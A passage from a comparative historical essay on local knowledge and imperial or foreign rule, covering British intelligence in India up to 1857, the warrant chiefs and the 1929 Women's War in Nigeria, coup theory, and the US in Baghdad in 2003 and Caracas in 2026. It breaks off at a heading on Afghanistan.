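Bayly supports his argument by comparing north India with the frontiers. In Nepal from 1814 to 1816, in Burma from 1824 to 1826, and in the north-west, the British could not get inside local networks and faced what he calls a "virtual information famine", which slowed their advance and at times endangered their power as a whole. During the Nepal war, the head of the Company's postal and intelligence department tried to use the connections of Brahmins from the hills, but he was having to build in wartime the kind of network the Company had found already in place on the plains.

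This comparison is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of intelligence, because mountains, disease and long supply lines also hampered the British in these places. They still won the wars in Nepal and Burma, and annexed the Punjab in 1849. Their one outright disaster was the occupation of Kabul, which ended in 1842 with the destruction of the retreating garrison. Elsewhere, ignorance mainly made the Company's victories slower and more expensive. Bayly stresses the cumulative cost, which weakened the Company's government.

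### From people to paper

Even on the plains, the Company never acquired everything that Indian rulers had known. Bayly distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that it lacked. Patrimonial knowledge was a ruler's detailed acquaintance with his nobles and magnates. Affective knowledge came from sharing a religion with people or marrying into their families. Earlier Indian rulers had taken wives from different regions partly to learn what was happening there. A British official could hire a harkara, but he could not pay to join the families and congregations where people talked freely.

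Until the 1820s the Company made up for some of this through close dealings with Indian elites. The historian Guido Abbattista, in a chapter of Griffo and Tagliaferri's *From the History of the Empire to World History* (2019), explains Bayly's view that this changed after 1830. Officials put more faith in surveys, statistics, schools and Western science, and reclassified what Indians told them according to British ideas. They collected far more information, but less of it came from people they knew well. The change also appears in legal records. Clerks mentioned people's castes unsystematically in the police reports and deeds of earlier decades, but by the 1830s they always recorded caste in criminal cases.

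One result was what Bayly calls an "information panic", in which officials knew that something was happening among their subjects, could not find out what, and imagined a hidden enemy. He places these panics below the level of the district office, "in the zone of ignorance", where the state's recorded knowledge met the much greater knowledge of local people. Roque considers the concept innovative but loosely defined.

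Bayly's leading example is the campaign against thuggee, which the British officer William Sleeman led in the 1830s. Thugs were robbers who befriended travellers and strangled them. Sleeman relied on approvers, prisoners who escaped execution by testifying against other men, and he came to believe in a hereditary brotherhood that killed across India in the name of the goddess Kali. An 1836 law made membership of a thug gang punishable by life imprisonment, so prosecutors no longer had to prove a particular murder. The courts tried thousands of men.

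The approvers led officials to buried bodies, and gangs certainly murdered travellers, but many historians doubt that the gangs formed a vast religious conspiracy. An approver stayed alive by naming accomplices and telling his captors stories they found convincing. Sleeman compared the approvers' accounts, but men who had belonged to the same gangs and then talked to the same interrogators were not independent witnesses. Innocent men could lose their freedom or their lives because of the errors. The campaign made Sleeman's career, and the government had little reason to discover that its informants had misled it.

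### The failure of 1857

On 10 May 1857 Indian soldiers at Meerut, north-east of Delhi, mutinied and killed British officers and civilians. The next day they reached Delhi and proclaimed the aged Mughal emperor, Bahadur Shah, their leader. Much of the Company's Bengal army joined them over the following weeks, along with many landholders and peasants.

There had been warnings for months. In January soldiers near Calcutta complained that the cartridges for a new rifle were greased with cow and pig fat, which would defile both Hindus and Muslims. A general at nearby Barrackpore wrote in February that his station was like a mine ready to explode. In March a soldier there, Mangal Pandey, attacked his officers. Meanwhile village watchmen across north India were passing chapatis, a kind of flatbread, from village to village. Officials asked what this meant but got conflicting answers, and many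 of the watchmen seem not to have known. On the evening of 9 May an Indian officer at Meerut told Lieutenant Hugh Gough that the troops would rise the next day. Gough told his superiors, who dismissed the story.

The British therefore had access to some of the relevant facts. The cartridges were a plain grievance and Gough's informant was almost exactly right, although the chapatis may have had nothing to do with the revolt and nobody could have explained a plan that did not yet exist. The second problem was that Gough's superiors did not believe a revolt on this scale could happen. Abbattista describes a government so sure of the superiority of Western knowledge that it could hardly conceive of a great uprising. The publisher's summary of Bayly's book likewise attributes the failure partly to officials misreading what informants told them. A ruler with affective knowledge might have heard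 how angry the soldiers were from someone he trusted enough to believe.

Arnold points out that the revolt spread partly through the new postal service and printing presses the British had introduced, as well as through traditional placards and proclamations.

### Retaking Delhi

From June 1857 a British-led force camped on a ridge outside Delhi, too weak to storm the city. William Hodson ran its intelligence department. His chief agent, Rajab Ali, was a munshi who had worked for British officials before the revolt. He received letters smuggled out by people inside the walls. Another munshi, Jiwan Lal, who had long served the British at Delhi, stayed in the city and sent out news of the rebels' numbers and quarrels. The British had failed to foresee the revolt, but within weeks they were again receiving reports from inside an enemy court.

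The informants had reasons to help. Some were old employees, some had suffered from looting and forced loans, and all could expect rewards if the British won. The questions were also easier than those of the previous winter. Hodson needed to know how many men had arrived and when they would attack, and the British could soon check the answers. Nobody could have checked a prediction about the Bengal army's loyalty in that way.

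The British stormed Delhi on 14 September and held all of it about a week later. Information alone would not have been enough, since they had to wait for heavy guns and reinforcements, many of them Indian, from the Punjab. Intelligence may have mattered more in the capture of the emperor. Mirza Ilahi Bakhsh, a relative by marriage, persuaded the emperor not to leave with the rebel army and told Hodson where he had gone. Hodson captured him on 21 September, which deprived the rebels of the one figure most of them had acknowledged.

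According to Roque, Bayly thinks the British survived the information war only because of the electric telegraph. The best evidence comes from the first days of the 1857 rebellion. Operators at Delhi sent a warning north on 11 May, and two days later officers at Lahore disarmed their Indian regiments before the men could act. Officials had misjudged their soldiers everywhere, but the telegraph let them use news of one garrison's disaster to save another. Still, "only" seems too strong. Most of the Company's troops in the south and west did not rebel, the government of Hyderabad stayed on its side, and Nepal, where the British had struggled badly for information forty years earlier, sent thousands of soldiers to help them. Winning over one ruler took far less local knowledge than judging the mood of a hundred garrisons.

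The war lasted into 1858 and beyond, and the British won it with great brutality. Parliament abolished the Company's rule that year and put India under the Crown. The recovery of Delhi supports the acquisition view, because an outsider with money, guns and old contacts got the facts it needed in time. The outbreak itself supports the local-knowledge view, because the Company had ruled much of north India for half a century and still misjudged the men it paid and drilled every day. The British survived that mistake because they had reserves elsewhere. A ruler without them would probably have lost everything in May. Victory did not make the country easier to understand. Sherpa and Goyal (2026), in *A Breakwater of Ignorance*, argue that anxiety about official ignorance, which the revolt had sharpened, led the state to invest in collecting still more knowledge.

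### Did Indians help to make colonial knowledge?

Historians disagree about how much British knowledge of India came from Indians. The anthropologist Bernard Cohn, as Abbattista summarises him, thought the British built colonial knowledge by themselves and projected it onto India. Edward Said's *Orientalism* (1978) had made a similar argument about Western scholarship on the East. Bayly replied that the British had depended on Indian informants and ideas throughout. Officials had to heed these informants in practice, he writes, "even if they despised and misrepresented them".

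Caste is the main example. Some scholars have called it a European invention, while Bayly thinks that Indians already had the concept and the British changed it by putting it into their classifications. Both accounts leave room for British power, but they differ on how much the British depended on Indians. If Indians helped to make the knowledge, the British remained vulnerable to informants' errors, private interests and omissions. They needed informants much less if they imposed the category themselves, because courts and tax offices could make people live by it whether or not it had been accurate, much like the land registers Scott describes.

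Arnold finds something "reassuringly civilised" in Bayly's account, which he thinks is hard to reconcile with the hatred and crude repression of the period. This is a fair objection to the picture of colonial rule as a dialogue, but it weakens the claim about dependence less, since a government can beat and imprison people without knowing what they are planning. The prosecutions for thuggee fit Cohn's view fairly well, because the state could enforce its own definition of a thug, but it could not make the soldiers at Meerut loyal by classifying them.

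Bayly's evidence comes mainly from Hindi-speaking north India, and he doubts that all colonies relied on local informants to the same degree. He suggests that a larger white settler community in southern Africa produced a different flow of information. The Company had no such community in India, so it had to get its news from Indians.

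## Warrant chiefs in south-eastern Nigeria, 1900–1930s

The East India Company had taken over a working system of spies and secretaries in India, but in northern Nigeria the British took over whole governments. By 1903 they had defeated the emirates, Muslim kingdoms with their own capitals, judges and tax collectors. Frederick Lugard, who led the conquest, left most of the ruling families in place and governed through them, with a few British officers supervising. Under this system, known as indirect rule, an officer had to understand the emir and his court, who already knew whom to tax and whom to watch.

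The Yoruba kingdoms of the south-west also suited the method. Margery Perham based *Native Administration in Nigeria* (1937) on nine months of travel and on confidential government reports. She found 12 British administrators and 47 colonial government police in Oyo Province, which had nearly 1.5 million people.

Most of the south-east had no kings. The Igbo, whom the British called the Ibo, lived in crowded palm forest between the Niger and Cross rivers, with the Ibibio to their south-east. Isichei's *The Ibo People and the Europeans* (1973) describes Igboland as very many small, independent polities. Conquest was slow, as in Maya Yucatán, because almost every small group had to be subdued separately. Perham counts military expeditions in eight districts in 1902, six more expeditions in 1903 and seven in 1904.

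The oracle of the Aro, a trading people, was the closest thing the region had to a central authority. Aro agents brought it disputes from a wide area. The British sent an expedition against the Aro in 1901, which some officers later regretted because nobody else had influence over so many communities.

### Making chiefs

Indirect rule required chiefs, so British officials appointed some by giving chosen men a warrant, a paper that made them judges in a Native Court. *The Warrant Chiefs* (Afigbo 1972), the standard history, dates the system from 1891, when British control hardly reached beyond the coast, to 1929.

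Perham describes several ways men obtained warrants. Some had real authority, but only within their own small group. Others were ambitious and knew how to attract an officer's attention, or were rich enough to bribe a mass meeting into choosing them. People also had good reason to mislead an officer who arrived with soldiers and asked for their leader. Some communities reportedly hid their elders and presented a man they could spare.

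A British officer could mistake a family's spokesman for its head even when nobody meant to deceive him. In one extended family at Nsukka, in northern Igboland, the head's younger brother came out to meet British officers because he held a title that made him the family's representative to strangers.

The warrant chiefs tried cases from areas with as many as 100,000 people, some of whom had to walk twenty or thirty miles to court. Officials also used local headmen to obtain porters and labourers, sometimes under a 1901 law that punished disobedience to the heads of the coast's trading houses. The government had extended this law to inland districts where no such houses existed. When Lugard united northern and southern Nigeria in 1914, he withdrew the British officers who had presided over the courts. Much of their power passed to the court clerk, whom some chiefs called "Master" and who could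 read the forms and was always there.

In *Transition to Modernity*, Brown (2011) argues that the warrants destroyed older checks on leaders by making chiefs answer to the colonial government instead of their communities. The anthropologist C. K. Meek showed how those checks had worked at Nsukka by tracing the groups to which one man, Ugu, and his three wives belonged. Their extended family had 111 members and was one of six in a kindred, a larger group that claimed a common ancestor and probably had 600 or 700 people. Kindreds combined into larger groups, and these into the "town" of Nsukka, whose council met very rarely. Elders, priests and holders of purchased titles shared authority at every level, and whoever presided could seldom give orders to another kindred. Senior women had their own organisation, which helped regulate the markets.

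In such a place the question "who is the chief?" had no correct answer, but officials always got an answer because somebody would accept the warrant. Meek often noted that a group's leading man was not its warrant chief. He also pointed out that appointing better men would not have helped, since no individual had any right to judge families outside his own group. Even a complete and accurate list of every important man in Igboland would not have solved the officials' problem.

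### Tax before reform

The government had evidence of the trouble well before 1929. In 1922 its Secretary for Native Affairs reported that Britain was really ruling the south-east through a junior service of half-educated Africans, many of them strangers to the district. He called the court messengers "licensed libertines". The governor, Hugh Clifford, agreed that officials needed to find out how people had governed themselves before British rule, but officers were busy and made little progress.

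Officials decided that a reformed system would need local treasuries, which meant taxing people directly for the first time. When a senior officer toured the region to explain the plan, the warrant chiefs told him their people would kill them, and offered to give back their caps of office. In 1927 opponents in Warri Province boycotted the palm trade and the courts for several months, and four people died when police suppressed the movement. Officials collected the tax elsewhere in 1928 without serious disturbances, with 500 extra police standing by.

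Before introducing the tax in part of Owerri Province, officials had concealed the purpose of their first count of men to avoid similar resistance, letting people think it was only a census.

### The Women's War

In September 1929 Captain J. Cook took temporary charge of the district that included Oloko, an Igbo community in Owerri Province. According to The National Archives' *Ogu Umunwanyi, Ekong Iban, Women's War* (2023), he found the tax lists confusing and ordered a new count that included women, children and livestock. The women of Oloko knew that a tax had followed the last count. They also had less money, because palm prices had fallen by up to 12% that year, as History Today's *The Women's War Breaks Out* reports. At a large meeting they agreed to act once they had definite news that the government would tax them.

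Okugo, the local warrant chief, sent a mission teacher named Mark Emeruwa to do the counting. On 23 November, according to History Today, a woman called Nwanyeruwa was pressing palm oil when Emeruwa told her to count her goats, sheep and people. She asked him if anyone had counted his mother. Within moments they grabbed each other by the throat, though accounts differ on who started the fight.

The women took this as the news they had been waiting for. They sent palm leaves around the neighbourhood as a call for help, and thousands came to "sit on" Okugo, a customary punishment in which women sang and danced around an offender's house day and night. The district officer arrested Okugo and threw the chief's cap of office to the crowd. A court sentenced Okugo to two years in prison, for assault according to Perham and for spreading alarming news according to the National Archives.

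Officials now said truthfully that they had no plan to tax women. The women did not believe them, even after fifty delegates had taken the train to Port Harcourt to question the province's senior British officer. Officials had concealed the purpose of the first count, so they found it harder to convince people of the truth about the second. But even a believable promise might not have been enough, since a witness quoted in *Peasants, Depression, and Rural Revolts* wanted the government to abolish the tax on men as well.

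The protest spread through markets, which stood every few miles and drew thousands of women. Nwanyeruwa became its symbol, and people across a wide area sent her money, but nobody commanded the protest. At Aba, a railway town, about 10,000 women looted European stores and a bank and freed the prisoners from the jail. The Oloko women sent a telegram asking them to stop. Elsewhere the crowds cared more about the Native Courts and the warrant chiefs, whose caps they demanded. They attacked courts in sixteen places and wrecked or burned most of them. The disturbed area covered about 6,000 square miles and was home to some two million people.

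At Utu Etim Ekpo, in Ibibio country, women arrived with charcoal on their faces and young ferns around their heads. Nearly all the African witnesses understood the ferns as a sign of war, but no European knew exactly what they meant. Many of the women were sure that soldiers would not shoot women, and compared themselves to vultures, which people left alone even in the market. Their misjudgement was worse than the Europeans', because troops and police killed eighteen of them at Utu Etim Ekpo.

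At Opobo the district officer agreed to meet seven leaders, but several hundred women came. They had him write down their demands, sign and stamp the document, and produce six typed copies, one for each section of the crowd. By then there were about 1,500 women. When they struck at him with sticks and a fence began to give way, troops fired. Thirty-one women and one man died. The National Archives dates the shooting to 16 December, Perham to the 17th.

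At Ikot Ekpene, by contrast, a missionary facing a crowd of three or four thousand pushed his way through to the leader and persuaded her to summon the headwomen of the 59 "towns" represented there. He then got the district officer to issue a typed slip for each town settling the women's grievances. He worked through the women's own way of representing themselves, which the government had not used in thirty years of choosing chiefs.

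The death toll varies by source. According to Hansard (1930), the official record of debates, a minister told Parliament in January 1930 that 48 people had died: six at Abak, four at Utu Etim Ekpo and 38 at Opobo. Perham's later figures for Utu Etim Ekpo and Opobo add up to 50, which is also Brown's total. The National Archives adds two women whom a British doctor hit with his car. The protesters seriously injured nobody.

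The government had regained control by 20 December. It then punished whole communities by fining them and burning houses. In June 1930 Hansard recorded an allegation that the village of Umudike had suffered both punishments without having taken part. The minister had no information but asked the colonial government for a report.

### Learning afterwards

A two-man inquiry took less than a month to clear everyone responsible for the shootings. A second commission, with two Africans among its six members, heard 485 witnesses between March and May 1930, including many of the women. It blamed the revolt mainly on the expected tax but also on hatred of the Native Courts. The Secretary of State in London criticised the government for imposing direct taxation on people whose society it had never properly studied.

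The commission also struggled to gather information. Much of the testimony passed through interpreters working between languages that were not their own, and one witness could not report what the women had sung because he did not know their dialect. The newspaper *West Africa* complained that even after the report nobody knew how the women had mobilised so fast. Officials thought such protests were unprecedented, though the report described several by women in the same provinces during the 1920s.

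From 1930 the government ordered its officers to investigate clan by clan, and brought Meek from the north to advise them. Under the new instructions, officers had to find out what groups people belonged to, and who judged disputes and carried out decisions within them. They were to ignore existing boundaries and get people's consent to any change. By the end of 1934 they had written 199 reports. Most of the officers, including Meek, had not mastered the local languages, and Perham says that no administrator had ever mastered Igbo. More thorough studies, Margaret Green's of the Igbo and Sylvia Leith-Ross's of Igbo women, were still under way when Perham was writing, and by then many of the new courts were already sitting.

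The reforms replaced the small benches of warrant chiefs with large groups of elders or family heads from much smaller areas. Warri Province went from 52 courts to 250, and some benches had more than a hundred judges. One clan remarked that a court should not be a market and had its villages take turns. Officers had expected such adjustments, which partly made up for what they still did not know.

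Perham saw encouraging results. In some places that had needed police to collect the tax, the new councils collected the full amount within weeks or even days. Lower rates may have helped, since the government cut the tax in parts of Owerri in 1934. But she also heard complaints that the new courts were as corrupt as the old ones, and thought the reforms had probably done very little to reduce people's distrust of the government. She may still have been too generous, as she admitted, because most of her information came from officials.

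A missionary told her about a town where small shrines had reappeared at the crossroads after about twenty years. When he asked why, people said they had put them up only to please their district officer. Officials were now asking better questions, but people could still tell them what they seemed to want to hear.

Women gained less from the revolt than their part in it might suggest. According to the National Archives, some replaced warrant chiefs or served on courts. But Perham reports that supporting women's organisations alongside the men's would require more knowledge than officials had.

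### How much the mistake cost

The British began a systematic study of how the people of the south-east governed themselves nearly thirty years after the Aro expedition, and took about five more years to get the first 199 reports. Despite this delay, they put down the revolt in about a month, went on collecting the tax, and ruled Nigeria until 1 October 1960. The women of Opobo and Utu Etim Ekpo suffered most of the harm caused by the government's ignorance.

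For some purposes the warrant chiefs were also good enough. They supplied labour and helped to bring in revenue, and Brown thinks the colonial state existed mainly for control and extraction. If so, officials kept a false answer for so long partly because it was useful to them. The 1922 report partly supports this, since the government knew seven years before the revolt that the courts were in serious trouble and introduced the tax before reforming them.

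The case is still a problem for the acquisition view, because the officials had force, money and plenty of people willing to talk to them. They could have checked every fact about a candidate for a warrant and still have appointed a man most of his district had no reason to obey. But to avoid this mistake, they needed the general idea that a society can keep order without a ruler, rather than detailed knowledge of each village. They had seen evidence for that idea while fighting the Igbo one community at a time.

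The reforms did not settle what role chiefs should have. G. I. Jones, a former administrator in the district that included Oloko, became an anthropologist at Cambridge. In 1957, according to Cambridge's African Studies Centre, the regional government brought him back to inquire into the role of "chiefs and natural rulers".

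## Taking a capital: Baghdad in 2003 and Caracas in 2026

In south-eastern Nigeria the British found no ruler to capture and no court to take over. Iraq in 2003 and Venezuela in 2026, by contrast, each had a president, a capital, and ministries that paid the police and sold the oil. American forces drove Saddam Hussein from power in three weeks and seized Nicolás Maduro in one night, but they treated the people who had worked for each man very differently.

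### Why a capital can be a chokepoint

A few thousand soldiers in a capital may be able to change what an army spread across the country expects to happen, even though they cannot force it to obey them. *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, explains military coups this way, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. Many of the interviews took place in Ghana, according to a review by the analyst Mitchell Sutton.

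Singh compares three theories of coups, listed in a review on the national-security site Lawfare. A coup may be like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or like an election, in which officers back the side they prefer. Singh favours the third theory, that a coup is a coordination game in which each officer mainly wants to end up on the same side as the others. As The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains, an officer can hardly tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. The plotters therefore need people to believe that they have already won.

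An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an officer loses 10 points if he ends up on the losing side, and likes the government enough to gain 1 point from supporting it. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, supporting the government is worth 1 − 10p to him and joining the coup is worth −10(1 − p), so he does better by joining once p exceeds 0.55. An officer with no preference would switch at 0.5, so mild loyalty makes very little difference. A devoted officer, who gains 8 points from supporting the government, would hold out until p reached 0.9.

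Singh gives a chapter to the failed Soviet coup of August 1991, which shows that plotters in high office can still fail to convince other officers that a coup will succeed. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB. But on the first evening, state television showed one of the plotters with trembling hands and Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank. Officers who saw this had good reason to doubt that their colleagues would support the coup, and it collapsed within three days.

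Singh also finds that coup attempts by commanders at the top of an army succeed most often, those by middle-ranking officers less often, and those by mutinous soldiers least often. A chief of staff can give orders through the normal chain of command, and each officer expects the others to obey, so he may not need to know what a particular colonel thinks of him. A captain doesn't have this advantage and has to find out whom he can trust.

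This supports the acquisition view, with some reservations. Generals may also succeed more often because they have worked with their colleagues for decades and know them better. The dataset lists only attempts, so it leaves out plotters who misjudged a friend and went to prison before they could act. Nearly everyone in it was also an insider who already knew which units mattered and whose example others would follow.

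A foreign army can remove a ruler without this knowledge. But thousands of officers and officials then have to guess whom everyone else will obey. Their guesses can bring down a government quickly, as in Kabul in 2021, or keep one running, as when the Incas went on obeying the captive Atahualpa.

### Baghdad

American and British forces invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003, and American troops took the centre of Baghdad on 9 April, but Saddam Hussein escaped. The Pentagon had given soldiers playing cards with the names of the regime's most wanted members, but the cards did not lead them to him. Soldiers near his home town of Tikrit spent months working out how the families of his bodyguards and drivers were related. In December one of these little-known men told them where Saddam was hiding.

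Saddam's capture did not end the fighting, because an insurgency had started months earlier. Many accounts blame the insurgency on two orders by L. Paul Bremer, the American who headed the occupation government. On 16 May, four days after he reached Baghdad, Bremer barred the top four ranks of Saddam's Baath Party from public employment. The same order removed ordinary party members from the top three levels of management in ministries, universities and hospitals. On 23 May he dissolved the army, the defence ministry and the intelligence services.

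Estimates of how many people lost civilian posts range from about 20,000 to about 100,000. Party membership had often been a condition of promotion, so the first order dismissed experienced managers and head teachers along with the men who had run the repression. The armed forces had nearly 400,000 members on paper. Their officers knew where the weapons depots were and which of their former soldiers would respond if called. The officers had also lost their salaries and much of their standing, which gave them a reason to use that knowledge against the occupation.

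Bremer could have learned most of this by asking, and several people told him unprompted. The CIA's station chief in Baghdad warned that the first order would drive tens of thousands of Baathists underground. Jay Garner, whom Bremer was replacing, also objected. An American colonel, Paul Hughes, was arranging emergency payments to Iraqi soldiers and had collected the names of more than 100,000 who wanted them. As at Meerut in 1857, the information reached someone who could have acted on it but did not.

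Bremer's defence is that the army had already dissolved itself. Most of its conscripts were Shia Muslims who had gone home, and looters had stripped the barracks. Recalling the soldiers would have meant bringing back an officer corps dominated by Sunni Muslims, which the Shia majority and the Kurds had good reason to fear. This is a serious argument against reassembling the old army in May 2003, but a weaker one for leaving hundreds of thousands of trained men without pay. Within weeks, Bremer's own administration had agreed to give most career soldiers a monthly stipend.

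Former officers helped to organise the insurgency, and some later held senior positions in Islamic State. But most of the dismissed soldiers did not fight. American estimates from 2004 put the number of insurgents at around 20,000. Even if all of them had been former soldiers, they would have made up only about 5% of the old armed forces, though that was still enough to do enormous damage.

The violence also had other causes. American troops killed protesters in Fallujah in late April, before either order. The invading force was too small to guard the weapons depots or stop the looting, which gutted 17 of Baghdad's 23 ministry buildings. Foreign jihadists arrived, and many Sunnis feared what a Shia-led government would do to them. The orders probably made the insurgency larger and more competent, but nobody can say how large it would have been without the orders.

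Later in 2003, the occupation government handed the removal of Baathists to a committee of Iraqi politicians under Ahmed Chalabi, a former exile who had lobbied for the invasion. Chalabi knew far more about Iraqi politics than Bremer did, but he also had rivals to exclude, and the committee applied the rules more harshly than Bremer had intended. Bremer later called the handover a mistake.

### Seizing Maduro

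American forces entered Caracas at about two in the morning on 3 January 2026 and left with Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president since 2013, and his wife, Cilia Flores. The operation took about two and a half hours and killed dozens of Venezuelan and Cuban personnel and at least two civilians. By that afternoon Maduro was in New York to face charges of narco-terrorism conspiracy, and President Trump had announced that the United States would "run" Venezuela and sell its oil, as Fortune (2026) reported.

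The raid itself required a great deal of local knowledge, nearly all of it about Maduro. The CIA had placed a small team in Venezuela in August 2025. General Dan Caine, the highest-ranking American officer, said the team learned where Maduro lived and travelled, and even "what he ate, what he wore, what were his pets" (RNZ, 2026). Commandos rehearsed in an exact replica of his safe house. The agency also had a source close to Maduro who could pinpoint his location during the raid, according to a Reuters report in Dawn.

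Washington was offering a $50 million reward for information leading to Maduro's arrest, but nobody has said publicly when the CIA recruited the source or what it promised in return. WSB Radio's *CIA source inside Maduro's government aided U.S. operation* describes the source as one part of a network that also included overhead surveillance and intercepted communications. In September the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, credited his agency's hackers and said that the troops had seized Maduro within four minutes of landing, as Matishak (2026) reported in *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro*. Officials tend to praise their own departments, so the relative importance of the spy and the hackers remains uncertain. But the planners clearly had several ways to check where Maduro was sleeping, including satellite images, which did not depend on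 an informant's honesty.

Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice president and oil minister, became acting president. She has denied knowing about the operation in advance, as Pulzo's *Delcy Rodríguez habló de la captura de Maduro* (2026) reported in July.

### The people who stayed

Trump chose Rodríguez over Edmundo González, whom the State Department had called the rightful winner of the 2024 election, and the opposition leader María Corina Machado. One reason was a classified CIA assessment that senior Maduro loyalists were best placed to keep the country stable, according to two sources in Geo News' *CIA concludes 'regime loyalists' best suited to lead Venezuela after Maduro* (2026). In Singh's terms, Rodríguez was also the person officials would most readily expect one another to obey, because she was the sitting vice president.

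Diosdado Cabello, the interior minister, could have wrecked this plan because he had influence over the police, the intelligence agencies and the colectivos, groups of armed civilians on motorcycles who attack protesters. The United States had indicted him alongside Maduro and offered a $25 million reward for him, but the raiders did not take him. Reuters' *Exclusive-US talks with hardline Venezuelan minister Cabello began months before raid* (2026) reports that American officials had been in contact with him for months before the raid and had warned him not to turn his forces on the opposition. Two weeks after the raid, those forces were still largely intact. Reuters could not establish whether Cabello was heeding the warnings.

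Washington could use the sanctions and the indictment to put pressure on Cabello, and he could use his forces to put pressure on Washington. American officials did not need to know which local police commanders were loyal to him, as long as he knew and could control them. They had replaced thousands of judgements about local actors with a few about ministers, so a mistake about Cabello could undo the whole arrangement.

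The Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition and U.S. Policy* (2026) describes how much of the old government had survived by August. Cabello was still interior minister, and Rodríguez's brother Jorge was president of the National Assembly. Rodríguez had removed some of Maduro's loyalists from the cabinet and extradited Alex Saab, whom the report calls a key money launderer for Maduro, to the United States. She had also replaced the defence minister with General Gustavo González López, a former head of military intelligence whom critics accuse of grave human rights abuses. These changes may have pleased Washington, but they also strengthened her position.

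The administration looked for other local help too. In August, Runrun.es' *Alejandro Betancourt* (2026) reported that the administration had hired Betancourt, a Venezuelan businessman, to help secure control over the government and industry. In October, a Spanish newspaper claimed that Washington was considering Cabello's removal, though The Rio Times' *Venezuela Cabinet Shake-Up Reported 19 Oct* (2026) stressed that the claim was unconfirmed.

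### What Washington obtained

The United States dealt with oil revenue first. Four days after the raid, it announced an energy deal whose text it has not published. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials work with trading companies to sell Venezuelan oil, put the proceeds in US-controlled accounts, then release money to Rodríguez's government. A State Department official said in April that $3 billion had passed through the accounts. In July Trump reportedly said that the United States had collected more than $13 billion. Outsiders cannot easily check either figure. The State Department first promised independent quarterly audits by the accounting firm KPMG, but by July an official was describing KPMG's work only as monitoring.

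Exports to the United States rose to 786,000 barrels a day in July, the most since 2019. Total production grew much less. In November, Montero reported in *Delcy Rodríguez asegura que producción petrolera en Venezuela creció 8.5 %* that Rodríguez put the increase at 8.5% over the past year. Washington therefore gained mainly by redirecting oil that Venezuela was already producing, which took little knowledge of how the oilfields worked.

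Rodríguez's government made other concessions. It loosened Venezuela's ties with Cuba and Iran, opened oil and mining to foreign investors, and supported an American strike that killed the leader of the criminal gang Tren de Aragua. It also released more than 800 political prisoners between January and May, though the Venezuelan rights group Foro Penal counted 382 still in prison in August. In return, the United States lifted its sanctions on Rodríguez. It also reportedly told federal prosecutors not to pursue her, although she had been a priority target for the Drug Enforcement Administration.

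Much of this looks like learning along the way. Roxanna Vigil (2026) judged in *Trump's Venezuela Policy Isn't Any Clearer a Month After Maduro's Capture* that most of the American plan seemed improvised, apart from the determination to control oil sales. Washington could improvise because Rodríguez's officials were still running everything else.

The Venezuelan government ran some things badly. After two earthquakes killed more than 6,100 people on 24 June, it took several days to send search and rescue teams to the worst areas. About 2,000 American military personnel joined the relief effort. Armed groups still controlled large parts of the country. On 9 November Trump said that the United States was totally in charge of Venezuela (Javier Mendoza, *Trump Says US Is in Charge of Venezuela*, 2026). Washington had a great deal of influence over Venezuela's president, oil money and foreign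 policy, but this fell far short of governing 27 million people.

### Comparing the two

Ten months after American troops took Baghdad, they were fighting a growing insurgency. Venezuela had nothing comparable ten months after the raid on Caracas, although some observers had predicted chaos if anyone removed Maduro by force. Keeping the old officials may explain the difference, but this comparison alone doesn't establish that.

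The two countries differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this. The United States occupied Iraq with well over 100,000 troops and set out to replace its political system, which threatened everyone who had done well under Saddam. In Venezuela it seized Maduro and his wife and offered most of the ruling party a way to survive. Iraq's army had scattered before Bremer dissolved it, while Venezuela's was still in its barracks. Venezuela also has no division like Iraq's between Sunnis and Shia. Rodríguez knew that what had happened to Maduro could happen to her, since Trump had reportedly threatened her with something worse. Ten months is also a short time, and the Inca empire seemed to be under Spanish control for longer than that before Manco's revolt.

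The two cases are also not independent, because anyone planning for Caracas in 2025 could read about Baghdad. An outsider with only general knowledge could have learned from hundreds of books that dismissing an entire army is dangerous, and so avoided Bremer's worst mistake. But it would still have needed someone to tell it whether Rodríguez could control the generals and what Cabello wanted, which is why the CIA's assessment and the private talks mattered.

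Keeping the old officials also made some aims easier to achieve than others. Rodríguez and Cabello could deliver oil revenue and order without giving up power, but a free election would probably remove them. By early July, Rodríguez had passed the constitution's 180-day limit for an acting president. In September, Rey Maté (2026) reported in *Sin elecciones a la vista* that Washington still considered the country unready to vote.

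Machado had spent ten months in exile, and several of her attempts to return had failed. In July, a senator's committee asked about claims that American officials had stopped her, and a State Department official replied that Venezuela needed more reforms before she could go back. She returned anyway on 25 October, to general surprise. Clare Ribando Seelke writes in a later edition of the congressional report that her return put pressure on both governments to speed up the transition. Machado wants elections in 2027, while American officials have spoken of late 2027 or early 2028. Negotiators, with Jorge Rodríguez leading the government's side, are still choosing the electoral council that would run the elections.

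## Informants and the United States in Afghanistan, 2001–2021

The planners of the Caracas raid were looking for one famous man and had several ways to confirm where he slept. In Afghanistan, American forces had to work out which of many thousands of armed men were their enemies. Satellites could not show them that, so they had to ask Afghans.

The United States could afford to consult many informants. It spent about $763 billion on the fighting and appropriated another $144.7 billion for reconstruction before it left, according to the *Final Report* (2025) of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR). Congress created that office in 2008 to audit the reconstruction spending. American forces also had drones, intercepted phone calls, and twenty years to learn from their mistakes.

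At first the Americans learned what they needed. The Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of Afghanistan, had sheltered the al-Qaeda leaders behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. That autumn a few hundred CIA officers and special forces soldiers, with cash and air support, joined Afghan militias already fighting the Taliban. Kabul fell in November, and Kandahar, the movement's southern stronghold, in December. Like Cortés, the Americans had joined a war in which local people knew whom they were fighting, and their trouble began when that war seemed to be over.

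### The raid at Khas Uruzgan

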